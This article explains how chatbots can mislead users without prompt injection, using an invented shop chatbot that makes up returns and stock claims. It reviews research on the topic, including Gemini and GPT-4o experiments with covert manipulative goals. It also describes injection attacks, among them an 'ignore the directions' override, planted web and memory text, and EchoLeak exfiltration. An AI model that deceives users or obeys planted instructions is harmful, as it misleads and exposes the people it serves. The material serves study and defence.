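# Chatbots that lead users into risky actions without prompt injection

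## What does it mean for a chatbot to trick its user?

A chatbot converses with people using a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. People ask chatbots which appliance to buy, whether a symptom matters and which papers they need at a border, and an answer can lead them to act in ways that harm them. This can happen through prompt injection, an attack that gets the model to follow instructions from someone with no right to give them. It can also happen with no outsider involved. The cause may be the company that runs the chatbot, a criminal who set it up, the way its developer trained it, or a mistake the chatbot states confidently.

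Whether any of these counts as a trick depends on some definitions, which an invented case can help test. Nora, who has a dog, tells the chatbot on a shop's website that she is about to order the Alder, a £90 vacuum cleaner. The chatbot replies that the Alder is fine for a home without pets, but that a lot of dog owners send it back. It adds that the shop's own Corvo, at £140, has a fifth more suction, and that only two remain at that price. Nora buys the Corvo.

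The suction figure is correct, but the rest is false. The shop has no record of dog owners returning the Alder, and it has three hundred Corvos in its warehouse. The Alder has the longer guarantee, does better in independent tests and would have suited Nora's flat better. In its standing instructions, the shop tells the chatbot to favour own-brand products and not to mention that it does so, but the instructions contain nothing about dogs or stock levels.

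### Who controls what

Nora sees a text box. Four things lie behind it, and different people control them.

The model's developer is usually an AI company, not the shop. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of human writing. People then rate its answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Both stages can leave habits that nobody chose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that human writing contains plenty of manipulation to imitate, and that a system rewarded in training for approval or clicks may earn more reward by manipulating people. The developer can retrain the model, and the shop can switch to another model or sometimes pay for extra training. Nora can do none of these things, and she may not know which model she is talking to.

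The system prompt is a set of standing instructions to the model from the operator, which is whoever deploys the chatbot (here, the shop). It is ordinary text that the shop can rewrite in a minute and that users normally never see. The own-brand line is in the system prompt. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also put their chatbots' covert goals there in the experiments for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

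Nora writes her own messages and can reread them, and the shop can usually read and store them too. Finally, the chatbot may use documents and tools, such as a product catalogue, a stock database or a web search. The shop decides which of these to connect, but other people often write their contents, such as a manufacturer's blurb or a customer's review. Nora knows only what the chatbot tells her about them.

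When Nora presses enter, software combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and any catalogue search results into one long text, and the model continues it. The reply doesn't reliably show where each sentence came from. The story about dog owners could have come from the catalogue or the shop's instructions, or the model could have made it up as plausible sales talk, and Nora couldn't tell which from reading it.

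### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or an action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Nora could have ordered the Alder anyway, so the chatbot's message was persuasion, though calling it that is not in itself a criticism.

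Rational persuasion works by giving someone relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The suction figure meets this standard on its own, but less well in context, because the chatbot gave the one measure on which the Corvo wins and left out the guarantee and the test results. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways a chatbot can alter the setting in which a person chooses. They also say that arguments in a language or jargon the listener cannot follow do not count as rational persuasion, however sound they are. A true paragraph on filter classes would therefore have failed if the user could not understand it.

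Their definition of manipulation has three conditions. The output is likely to shape what someone believes, prefers or does; it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision. The claim about the last two Corvos meets all three. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so an offer that is about to end hurries them and makes them less likely to look up the tests.

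Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief, as the remarks about stock and about dog owners both did. Manipulation doesn't require deception. If there really had been only two Corvos left, mentioning this every time Nora hesitated would still have played on her fear of missing out, without deceiving her.

Coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, usually with a threat. Nora wasn't coerced, though a shop that withheld a refund it owed her until she bought the Corvo would come closer to coercion. Nudging changes how the options are arranged, for instance by always listing the Corvo first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, meant subtle influences that help people choose better, so a shop that orders its list by profit margin uses the technique for a different purpose.

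Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. One defence of nudges is that a shop has to display some product first, so it may as well choose which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) has a good reply. Passengers on a packed underground train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that does not excuse one who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

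El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because most real conversations mix the two. The chatbot's short reply to Nora did so. It therefore makes more sense to judge single claims and tactics than whole conversations. Researchers do this when they count manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt.

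### Hidden, faulty or merely pushy

There is an older dispute about what makes influence manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as covert influence that exploits weak points in how people decide. Work on chatbots often follows them. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user cannot see. Nora's case fits, since she knew nothing of the own-brand line. The usual objection is that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are visible to their targets, yet most people would still call them manipulative.

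The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different test in 1996. He defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. Nora ended up believing something false about returns, focusing on suction rather than the guarantee, and worrying more about dog hair than the facts warranted.

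The two tests can give different results if the shop puts a banner above the chat announcing that the assistant recommends own-brand products. The banner removes much of the covertness, but the invented story about returns is still false. So a disclosure label may resolve the first complaint but not Noggle's.

A third group of accounts treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. These accounts fit a companion chatbot (one offered as a friend, partner or confidant) whose messages become reproachful when the user tries to say goodbye, but they barely apply to Nora's case.

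Experiments can partly show how hidden a chatbot's purpose is to real users. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a shopping assistant with a secret aim of selling them a bad product, and about 87% of them described it as helpful. The researchers infer that participants were largely unaware of the aim. That may be a little hasty, since they never asked directly about ulterior motives, and about 13% of this group mentioned signs of them unprompted. That share rose to about 29% among participants whose assistant also had a list of psychological tactics to draw on.

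### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Whether Nora came to harm is a separate question. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process, where something bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, where the person ends up worse off. Nora suffered both, because she decided on the basis of an invented story and paid £50 more for a machine that suits her less.

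Getting round someone's judgment and harming them can each happen without the other. Suppose the shop had told its chatbot to clear out the Alder, and the same false warning about stock had pushed Nora towards that machine. She would have got the better product and saved money, but the chatbot would still have got round her judgment. In El-Sayed and colleagues' example of the reverse, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and the child falls ill because of an allergy to an ingredient that the person had no way of knowing about.

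Susser and colleagues consider the first kind the deeper harm, even if nobody is worse off, because it challenges the person's autonomy and not just their finances. Philosophers more commonly hold that manipulation is at least presumptively wrong, though other considerations can outweigh this. But Sarah Buss argues that manipulation leaves its target choosing for herself and so need not undermine her autonomy, and Shlomo Cohen denies that it is even typically bad, because so much ordinary tact depends on it.

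A reader who sides with them still has a practical reason to care about process, because people who cannot make an informed choice are more likely to make a poor one. This is plausible but needs checking case by case. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments at Google DeepMind, how often a model used manipulative cues (its propensity) did not consistently predict how often people's beliefs or actions changed afterwards (its efficacy).

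Whether the outcome harmed the user is hard to judge because it depends on what the outcome is compared with. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. This is easy to apply to Nora, who had already settled on the Alder. If she had arrived undecided, we would have to guess what she would have bought without the chatbot, and it might have been worse than the Corvo. A chatbot can therefore change a user's choice without manipulating them, or manipulate them without leaving them worse off, so influence, manipulation and harm each need separate evidence.

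### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

The shop told its chatbot to favour own-brand products, but nobody told it to invent a story about dogs. If manipulation requires intent to manipulate, it is not obvious who had that intent.

Many accounts do require such a person. The definition by Susser and colleagues that El-Sayed and colleagues quote begins with the word "intentionally", and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as one in which an agent intentionally influences someone's attitudes. If a language model has no intentions, it cannot manipulate in this sense, and we have to look for a person behind it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) locates the intention in the designer, where evidence or the product's stated purpose can establish it. This works well enough for the own-brand steering but badly for the dog story, because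 the shop neither ordered nor foresaw it. Marcia Baron's looser requirement partly solves this problem, since it asks only for the aim of getting another person to do what one wants, together with recklessness about the means. A shop that tells a chatbot to push a product and never reads what it says to customers seems to meet that requirement.

The other approach looks only at how the influence works. El-Sayed and colleagues' working definition takes this approach, covering outputs and their likely effects but not anyone's purpose. An evaluator can therefore apply it to a transcript without determining what the model or the company behind it intended. However, the definition also seems to cover too much. For example, a chatbot might hallucinate, meaning that it generates a false statement as if it were fact, and tell a traveller that she doesn't need a visa when she does. The answer misrepresents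 information, is likely to convince her, and leads her to a worse decision, so under a literal reading of the definition it is manipulation. On the intent view, it is only a mistake, and the complaint against the operator is carelessness. But the intent view is too narrow, because it also excludes cases where training has led a chatbot to tell people soothing falsehoods without anyone planning it.

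*Rethinking Manipulation* takes a position in between, arguing that an influence can be non-accidental without being intentional if it has the function of affecting people. The wrong visa answer has no such function, but a false reassurance that persisted through training because raters liked hearing it arguably does.

Carroll and colleagues propose that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition requires no assumptions about minds. They concede that there is no agreed way to measure intent in this sense. One partial test would be to change the objective and see whether the behaviour changes with it. If the shop's instructions favoured the Alder instead, and the chatbot began telling customers that dog owners send back the Corvo, it would be hard to explain the story as an accident. Carroll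 and colleagues add that none of this relieves designers of responsibility.

One workable approach is to judge whether a message is manipulative by its effect on a person's reasoning, and to call it deceptive only if it creates a false belief that serves a goal someone has given the system, as the dog story served the shop's goal. By these definitions, the visa answer is neither, because the traveller reasoned properly from a false premise and her false belief served no such goal. She may still get stuck at the airport.

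### What the person does next

Nora lost money through her own action when she paid. Other people buy a subscription they do not need or send money to a fraudster. People also disclose passwords, diagnoses or an employer's documents, which is harder to undo than a purchase because nobody can make the recipient forget. A user may also click a link or install a program on a chatbot's recommendation.

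Approving an agent's actions is a newer case. An agent is a chatbot that can also act, for example by browsing, buying or running code, and many agents ask permission before an important step. The user may then decide based on a one-line summary that the agent itself wrote.

A user who follows a chatbot's advice about health, money or travel makes no transaction with the chatbot, and the harm may appear weeks later and somewhere else. The harm also depends heavily on the user. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that persuades users to count calories, which may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight.

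## How does this differ from prompt injection?

Nora's chatbot read the shop's instructions, her messages and the catalogue search results as one text. Suppose the shop had never asked for own-brand sales, but the maker of a third vacuum cleaner had added a line to its catalogue entry telling any AI assistant to warn dog owners against buying the Alder. Nora might have seen the same sentence on her screen, but an outsider would have taken over the shop's chatbot, and the shop would be a victim along with her. That would be prompt injection, which security engineers have been trying to stop since 2022.

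### One stream of text

In the best-known early demonstration of prompt injection, in September 2022, Riley Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the directions above and give the translation as "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. Goodside got the same result after adding a warning to his own instructions that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and that it must not listen to them.

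*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes a company that sells a translation service. The company writes a fixed opening ("Translate the following text from English to French"), and its software adds whatever the customer types to the end. The model receives the combined text and continues it. Nothing but the text itself indicates who wrote which part, so an instruction from the customer can override the company's.

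Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Careless websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor entered as a username, so a visitor who entered a fragment of code could delete the whole table of users. Programmers can prevent this by having the site send the command and the username separately, so that the database treats the username as data whatever it contains. Willison hoped for a language model that would keep instructions and input separate in the same way. One version of GPT-3 already had a field for each, but attackers could still give it instructions through the input field. By April 2023 he thought such a separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models are built.

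Other defences also failed quickly. Goodside suggested wrapping the untrusted text in quotation marks in a fixed data format, but Brian Mastenbrook found an input that appeared to get round the quoting. Some people proposed using a second model to detect attacks. Marco Buono then wrote an input that also included instructions for the detector to report no attack, and it did. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

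Willison credits a Twitter user, himbodhisattva, with coining the term "prompt injection" on 13 May 2022. In *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the security company Preamble claims that it discovered the attack earlier and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May.

In these early examples, the attacker types directly into the tool, which makes them direct injections. In an indirect injection, the attacker instead leaves text where the chatbot will later read it, such as on a web page or in an email. Greshake and colleagues described this form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on applications they had built and on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

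In one harmless example, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, put a line on his website that greeted Bing and told it to mention that he was a time travel expert. According to Communications of the ACM's *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, Microsoft's assistant then described him as one. Anyone who asked the assistant about Riedl would have got the false answer without seeing the line that caused it.

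### The state of the problem in 2026

Nobody has found a complete fix for prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of a widely used security checklist, says it is unclear whether any fool-proof prevention exists. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Before Fortune's report, researchers had manipulated the agent in OpenAI's new browser with a few words hidden in a Google Doc.

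Prompt injections now fail far more often than they succeed, at least against leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models acting as agents. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

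Even 0.5% is not very reassuring, because an attacker would expect about one success in 200 tries, and many more than 200 assistants may read a single planted web page. Because results for particular models go out of date quickly, the organisers planned to repeat the contest every quarter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, with scenarios that include data theft, data destruction and unintended payments.

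In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks, put prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases. That may be right, but the public count cannot confirm it. OWASP ranks misinformation seventh overall but counts it among the leading threats by number of incidents. Misinformation here means false or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a decision, which a chatbot can produce without an attacker.

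### Three questions for sorting cases

Three questions distinguish prompt injection from other ways a chatbot can lead someone into harm: who wrote the text that influenced the model, whether that party was entitled to instruct it, and whether the model or the person made the final decision that led to the harm. The model makes that decision if its output directly triggers the damaging act, as when an agent sends an email. In Nora's case, the decision was hers, because nothing bad could happen until she paid.

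"Entitled" here means only that someone is in charge of the chatbot, and that person can still give it bad instructions. A shop is entitled to write its chatbot's system prompt, just as it is entitled to brief its sales staff, and it can tell either of them to mislead customers. A fraudster who sets up his own chatbot is also entitled to instruct it. A chatbot may therefore be following instructions to mislead users even when there has been no prompt injection.

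The table applies the three questions to seven cases. Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or similar secrets.

| Case | Who wrote the text that moved the model? | Entitled to give that instruction? | Whose decision completes the harm? | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant forward its user's emails | An outsider | No | The model's | Yes |
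| Hidden text on a web page makes an assistant phish its own user | An outsider | No | The person's | Yes, and the user is manipulated too |
| A shop's system prompt makes its chatbot push sponsored goods | The operator | Yes | The person's | No |
| False reviews, containing no instructions, mislead a chatbot that recommends products | Outsiders | They gave no instruction | The person's | No, though outsiders planted the falsehood |
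| A companion chatbot pleads with its user to stay | The operator, or nobody if the habit comes from training | Yes, or the question does not arise | The person's | No |
| A model invents a login address | Nobody | The question does not arise | The person's | No |
| A customer talks a car dealer's chatbot into a one-dollar sale | The user | No, since customers don't set prices | The model's, if it can close a sale | Yes, in the direct form |

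Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher* describes how the security company used planted content to make Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT phish their users. A message that might have looked suspicious from an unknown sender instead comes from an assistant the user chose to consult. The attack works only if the model obeys the planted instructions and the user then follows the link, so better protection against injection would stop it.

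The false reviews are harder to classify, as Riedl's website helps to show. He included a line telling the assistant to mention that he was a time travel expert. If he had simply stated that he was one, the page would have contained a lie but no instruction, and the assistant might still have repeated it. A filter that looks for instructions could catch the line he wrote but not the plain lie. Some marketing is similarly hard to classify. Communications of the ACM describes a start-up, Profound, that helps brands get favourable treatment from chatbots, partly by producing articles and social media posts that may be true but contain phrases chosen to steer the models.

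After Willison wrote about an attack on a coding agent, a reader objected in August 2026 that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison (2026) agreed that the attack was not a classic prompt injection and suggested calling it a "confused environment attack", because the exploit came from the agent's working environment.

Some text that manipulates a chatbot contains neither a readable instruction nor a false claim that someone could check. Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard Business School, for example, generated strings of characters that look like gibberish to people but change which products a model recommends. These strings are probably closer to prompt injection than to false reviews, because an outsider uses them to control the model directly and they would not influence a human reader.

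When a companion chatbot pleads with a user to keep talking, the user can't tell from the plea what caused it. The operator may have told the chatbot to keep people talking, or training may have rewarded messages that did so. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the system prompt and probably some tests of the model without it.

In the car dealer case, the customer influences the chatbot instead of the other way around, and the business bears the loss. The customer is entitled to ask the chatbot to find a red car or explain the finance terms, but not to ask it to change the price. So whether someone is entitled to give an instruction depends on what the instruction is as well as who gives it.

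### How OWASP draws the line

OWASP keeps two relevant lists, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. Prompt injection is LLM01 on the language-model list, and the entry includes direct injections, which override the system prompt, and indirect ones, which arrive through outside sources. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition covers any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Nora's shop intended its chatbot to favour own-brand products, so that instruction falls outside LLM01.

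The list for agents appeared on 9 December 2025. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), illustrates ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, with hidden prompts that make workplace assistants leak data. It illustrates a separate entry, ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, with confident, polished explanations that led people to approve harmful actions. *OWASP ASI09 Explained*, from Zealynx, a company that sells security audits, describes ASI09 as the only entry on the list that targets the user's reasoning about what to approve.

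ASI09 still includes cases that begin with an injection. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, gives an example in *Agentic Security*, his slides for a January 2026 talk (Sotiropoulos, 2026). An attacker plants a false note in an office assistant's memory, which it keeps between tasks. The note later influences the assistant's check of a supplier payment, and the assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A finance employee then approves the fraudulent payment. The planted memory falls under ASI06, a separate entry on OWASP's list, and the mistaken approval falls under ASI09. One incident can fall under several entries because they describe weak points.

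OWASP's summaries differ on whether ASI09 needs an attacker. Sotiropoulos defines it as attackers exploiting people's over-trust through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations, whereas the launch announcement mentions only misleading explanations. The security company Aikido summarises the entry as covering "attackers or misaligned agents", which would mean an agent could exploit a user's trust without an attacker.

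A company that uses its chatbot against its own customers doesn't fit well under either LLM01 or ASI09. OWASP writes these lists to help developers and security teams protect their applications, and an application that pushes the Corvo is doing what the shop wants. Invented facts fit better, because the language-model list covers them under Misinformation. For those, OWASP advises basing answers on authoritative, current sources. That might have prevented the story about dog owners, but it wouldn't have removed the instruction to favour own-brand products.

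### What the difference changes in practice

An input filter scans untrusted material, such as web pages and incoming emails, and blocks anything that looks like an instruction. In the rival manufacturer's case, the filter might well catch the line planted in the catalogue. In Nora's original case, the catalogue contains no such line. The instruction to favour own-brand products is in the system prompt, which the filter has to let through for the chatbot to work.

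If engineers built the model Willison wanted in 2022, one that never mistakes data for instructions, it would stop the rival manufacturer completely. It would also follow the shop's instructions more faithfully, since stray text in the catalogue could not distract it. Separating data from instructions would not affect a habit acquired in training, because that habit doesn't come from any text the model is given.

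OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. This makes sense for an email assistant, which cannot send anyone's messages to strangers if it is blocked from writing to them. But Nora's chatbot caused harm through the text it showed her, and a shop cannot keep its chatbot's answers from customers without switching the chatbot off.

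Asking a person to confirm each important step has a similar weakness, since the finance employee in Sotiropoulos's example had a chance to refuse. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to check confirmation requests carefully. This is sensible if an attacker has hijacked an agent and the user can spot the strange payment, but it may achieve little if the agent has already convinced the user that the payment is routine.

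The two also leave different records. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, a real attack on Microsoft's Copilot. An employee asks the assistant to summarise an email thread, but a message planted in the thread asks for a reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments, and the assistant sends them. An investigator would find in the log a request for a summary followed by an outgoing email that the employee never asked for. Sotiropoulos recommends monitoring for warning signs that include unexpected tool use and new communication partners, and this attack could produce both.

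The log of Nora's conversation would show a question about a vacuum cleaner, an answer and a sale. An auditor could find the problem only by checking the chatbot's claim about stock against the warehouse records and looking for the returns it mentioned. If the shop monitors its chatbot mainly by sales, the conversation will look like a success.

Who is responsible also differs. After an injection, the main wrongdoer is the attacker, although the operator may also be at fault for connecting a poorly protected agent to people's email. When a system prompt orders the manipulation, the main wrongdoer is the operator. If the habit came from training, the developer is probably the first to blame, though an operator who noticed the habit and kept it because it was profitable would share the blame. This affects who is likely to uncover the problem. A company usually wants to find out if its chatbot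 has been hijacked, but a company that wrote the misleading instructions is already aware of them and controls the logs that would prove it. Outsiders may then have to test the chatbot themselves or obtain the system prompt from the company.

### Is injection just social engineering of a machine?

Social engineering is deceiving people into breaking security rules, as phishing emails do. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a form of social engineering specific to conversational AI, in which a third party misleads the model. On that view, misleading the model and misleading Nora are the same trick with different targets, so distinguishing them might seem unimportant.

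Recent changes in attacks give this objection some support. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than simple commands to override earlier instructions. For example, an attacker might write an email that appears to come from the compliance department and gives a believable reason for forwarding a file. A filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore the above" would miss it, and a new employee might fall for it too.

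The Decoder rejects the comparison between phishing and prompt injection, arguing that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, the model's inability to reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. That distinction fits the 2022 translation trick very well, since no human translator would have fallen for it. It fits the compliance email less well, because the model's mistake there resembles the employee's. Technique alone therefore can't separate the two problems, and it will probably become a less useful guide as attackers write more plausible messages.

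The distinction, however, depends on who is deceived rather than on technique. When an outsider deceives an email assistant, the assistant has nothing of its own to lose, and the harm falls on a user who may never have seen the message. Engineers can test the model against thousands of similar messages, retrain it or take away its access to email. They can't do any of this with Nora, who was deceived herself and then made the purchase. Taking the decision away from her would not be much of a remedy, because she is supposed to choose which vacuum cleaner to buy.

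Treating every case as social engineering would also obscure who gave the instruction. OpenAI describes prompt injections as instructions placed in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. Nora did not ask to be steered towards the Corvo either, but the shop put that instruction in its own system prompt.

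## How easily do people change their decisions after talking to a chatbot?

Nora switched vacuum cleaners after one short reply, but an invented customer can't show how many real customers would do the same. Some would have ordered the Alder anyway, and others might have switched after reading an ordinary product page. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers have to randomly assign people to make the same choice with or without talking to it.

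Akbulut and colleagues did this in nine experiments, published in March 2026. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

### A chatbot against a set of cards

Participants first marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards, and the rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Everyone marked the scale again, and the researchers offered them two ways to act on their view, one of which cost money.

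In the policy experiments, people considered a national issue, such as farm subsidies in India. They could sign a petition and give some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a further $1 on their split, knowing that it might double or halve. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some users groggy and a slower one that doesn't. They could ask to see a health adviser, or give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

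For everyone who used the chatbot, the model's system prompt contained a covert goal, such as moving the person towards the risky fund. For half of them, the prompt also instructed the model to use particular manipulative cues, which the researchers call explicit steering. For the other half, the prompt gave no tactics and instructed the model not to invent information or deceive anyone. Nora's shop was closer to this second version because it gave the model a goal but no tactics, though it never forbade lying.

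The cards were one-sided too. Participants whom the researchers wanted to steer towards the risky fund read three cards praising it and three criticising the steady one. The experiments therefore compare a biased chatbot with biased cards, and no participant received neutral information.

The table shows the share of people who moved in the intended direction or took each action, calculated from the study's published counts. "Switched" means someone crossed the midpoint of the scale to the intended side. "Firmed up" means someone who already leaned the intended way, or was exactly in the middle, moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

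| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot, covert goal only | Chatbot, covert goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: firmed up | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: firmed up | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
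| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: firmed up | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot had the most effect in finance, where both versions changed more beliefs than the cards and got more people to stake their bonus, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. In policy, both versions changed more beliefs and got more signatures than the cards, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, the only clear gain over the cards was in switching, and only for the version told to use manipulative cues.

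### How to read an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of switching are the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 327 people switched after talking to the chatbot instructed to use manipulative cues and 175 didn't, so the odds were 327 ÷ 175, or about 1.869. Among the card readers, 153 switched and 282 didn't, so the odds were about 0.543. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 3.44.

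An odds ratio of 1 means the chatbot and the cards did equally well, and a ratio below 1 means the cards did better. The chatbot switched 65% of people and the cards 35%, which is less than twice as many even though the odds ratio is 3.44. The odds ratio is closer to the ratio of the percentages when an outcome is rare. For policy donations, the odds ratio is 1.25, and the share who donated was about 1.2 times as high.

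Each ratio has a range that shows how far chance could have moved it. The range for the finance result is 2.63 to 4.51, so some effect is close to certain. The range for donations is 0.99 to 1.58, which just includes 1, the ratio that would mean no effect.

### More manipulation, hardly more success

In the policy experiments, the model used at least one of eight manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only the goal.

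The version of the chatbot that manipulated more than three times as often as the other did not change many more minds. Across the three subjects, the two versions had detectably different results on only three of the twelve outcomes (firming up in finance, and both belief measures in health), none of which was an action.

Manipulative cues may have a small effect. The version told to use them outperformed the other on all twelve outcomes, though often only slightly, and most of the comparisons were too weak to confirm a small difference. That version also had no instruction against deceiving people, so some of its advantage may come from being free to make things up. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown how much the two versions differed in their use of cues in finance and health.

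A model's propensity is a poor measure of its efficacy. Efficacy counts every change of mind, including those that came from a good argument or a better understanding of the question. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking through the finance task may have helped people grasp technical details that the cards didn't make clear. A model can also steer people effectively by selecting which true facts to present, without using any of the eight cues.

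Some cues may backfire. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it vilified a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the causation could be reversed, since a model may appeal to guilt when the user is already resisting.

The count of cues is rough because a second language model did the counting. That model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human reviewers only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be difficult. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to remain even with many counting errors, but the exact figures are unreliable.

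Developers would like to replace human participants with simulated ones, which are cheaper and can't be harmed. When Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants, the rates of manipulative cues in two versions of the chatbot roughly doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3% of replies. A third version, told only to help the simulated person decide, used such cues in 1.9% of replies. So a covert goal seems to lead to some manipulation even when the chatbot is told not to deceive.

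In the health experiments, the cards surprisingly outperformed the goal-only chatbot. Among people who already leaned the intended way, 58% of card readers became firmer in their choice, compared with 50% of those who talked to the chatbot. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it may be due more to the cards than to the chatbot. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and worked far better than the finance cards, which made only 17% of their readers firmer. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and rated its helpfulness at about 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in finance. The researchers suspect that the model's built-in caution about health made it stick closely to its script.

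Results in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to commit to an action even though their beliefs strengthened less. A firm that tests its chatbot only on British and American users could therefore badly misjudge its effects elsewhere.

### When one of the options is bad

A sensible person could choose either fund in the finance experiments, or either sleeping tablet, so those experiments can show that a chatbot changed people's choices but not that anyone chose badly. Showing that someone chose badly requires options that differ in quality, as in the 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues with the secretly biased shopping assistant.

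The participants were 233 people recruited through WeChat and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person faced three decisions, either about shopping or about an emotional problem. Every decision came with four options, one good and three "harmful", and a description of what an imaginary user needed.

In the shopping decisions, the good option met the user's needs and budget. One harmful option was unusually cheap, available only for pre-order and had almost no reviews, all signs of a scam. Another went over budget for features the user hadn't asked for. The third looked cheap but came with a subscription that would eventually cost more than the user could spend. In the emotional decisions, which included a quarrel with a close friend, the good option was to tackle the problem. The harmful ones were to avoid it, vent or blame oneself, which earlier research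 links to depression and anxiety. The decisions were hypothetical, so "harmful" describes how the researchers classed an option rather than what happened to a participant.

Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version of the model was meant to help. A manipulative version had the covert aim of promoting one of the harmful options. Its prompt set a reward of 100 points if the user came to prefer that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

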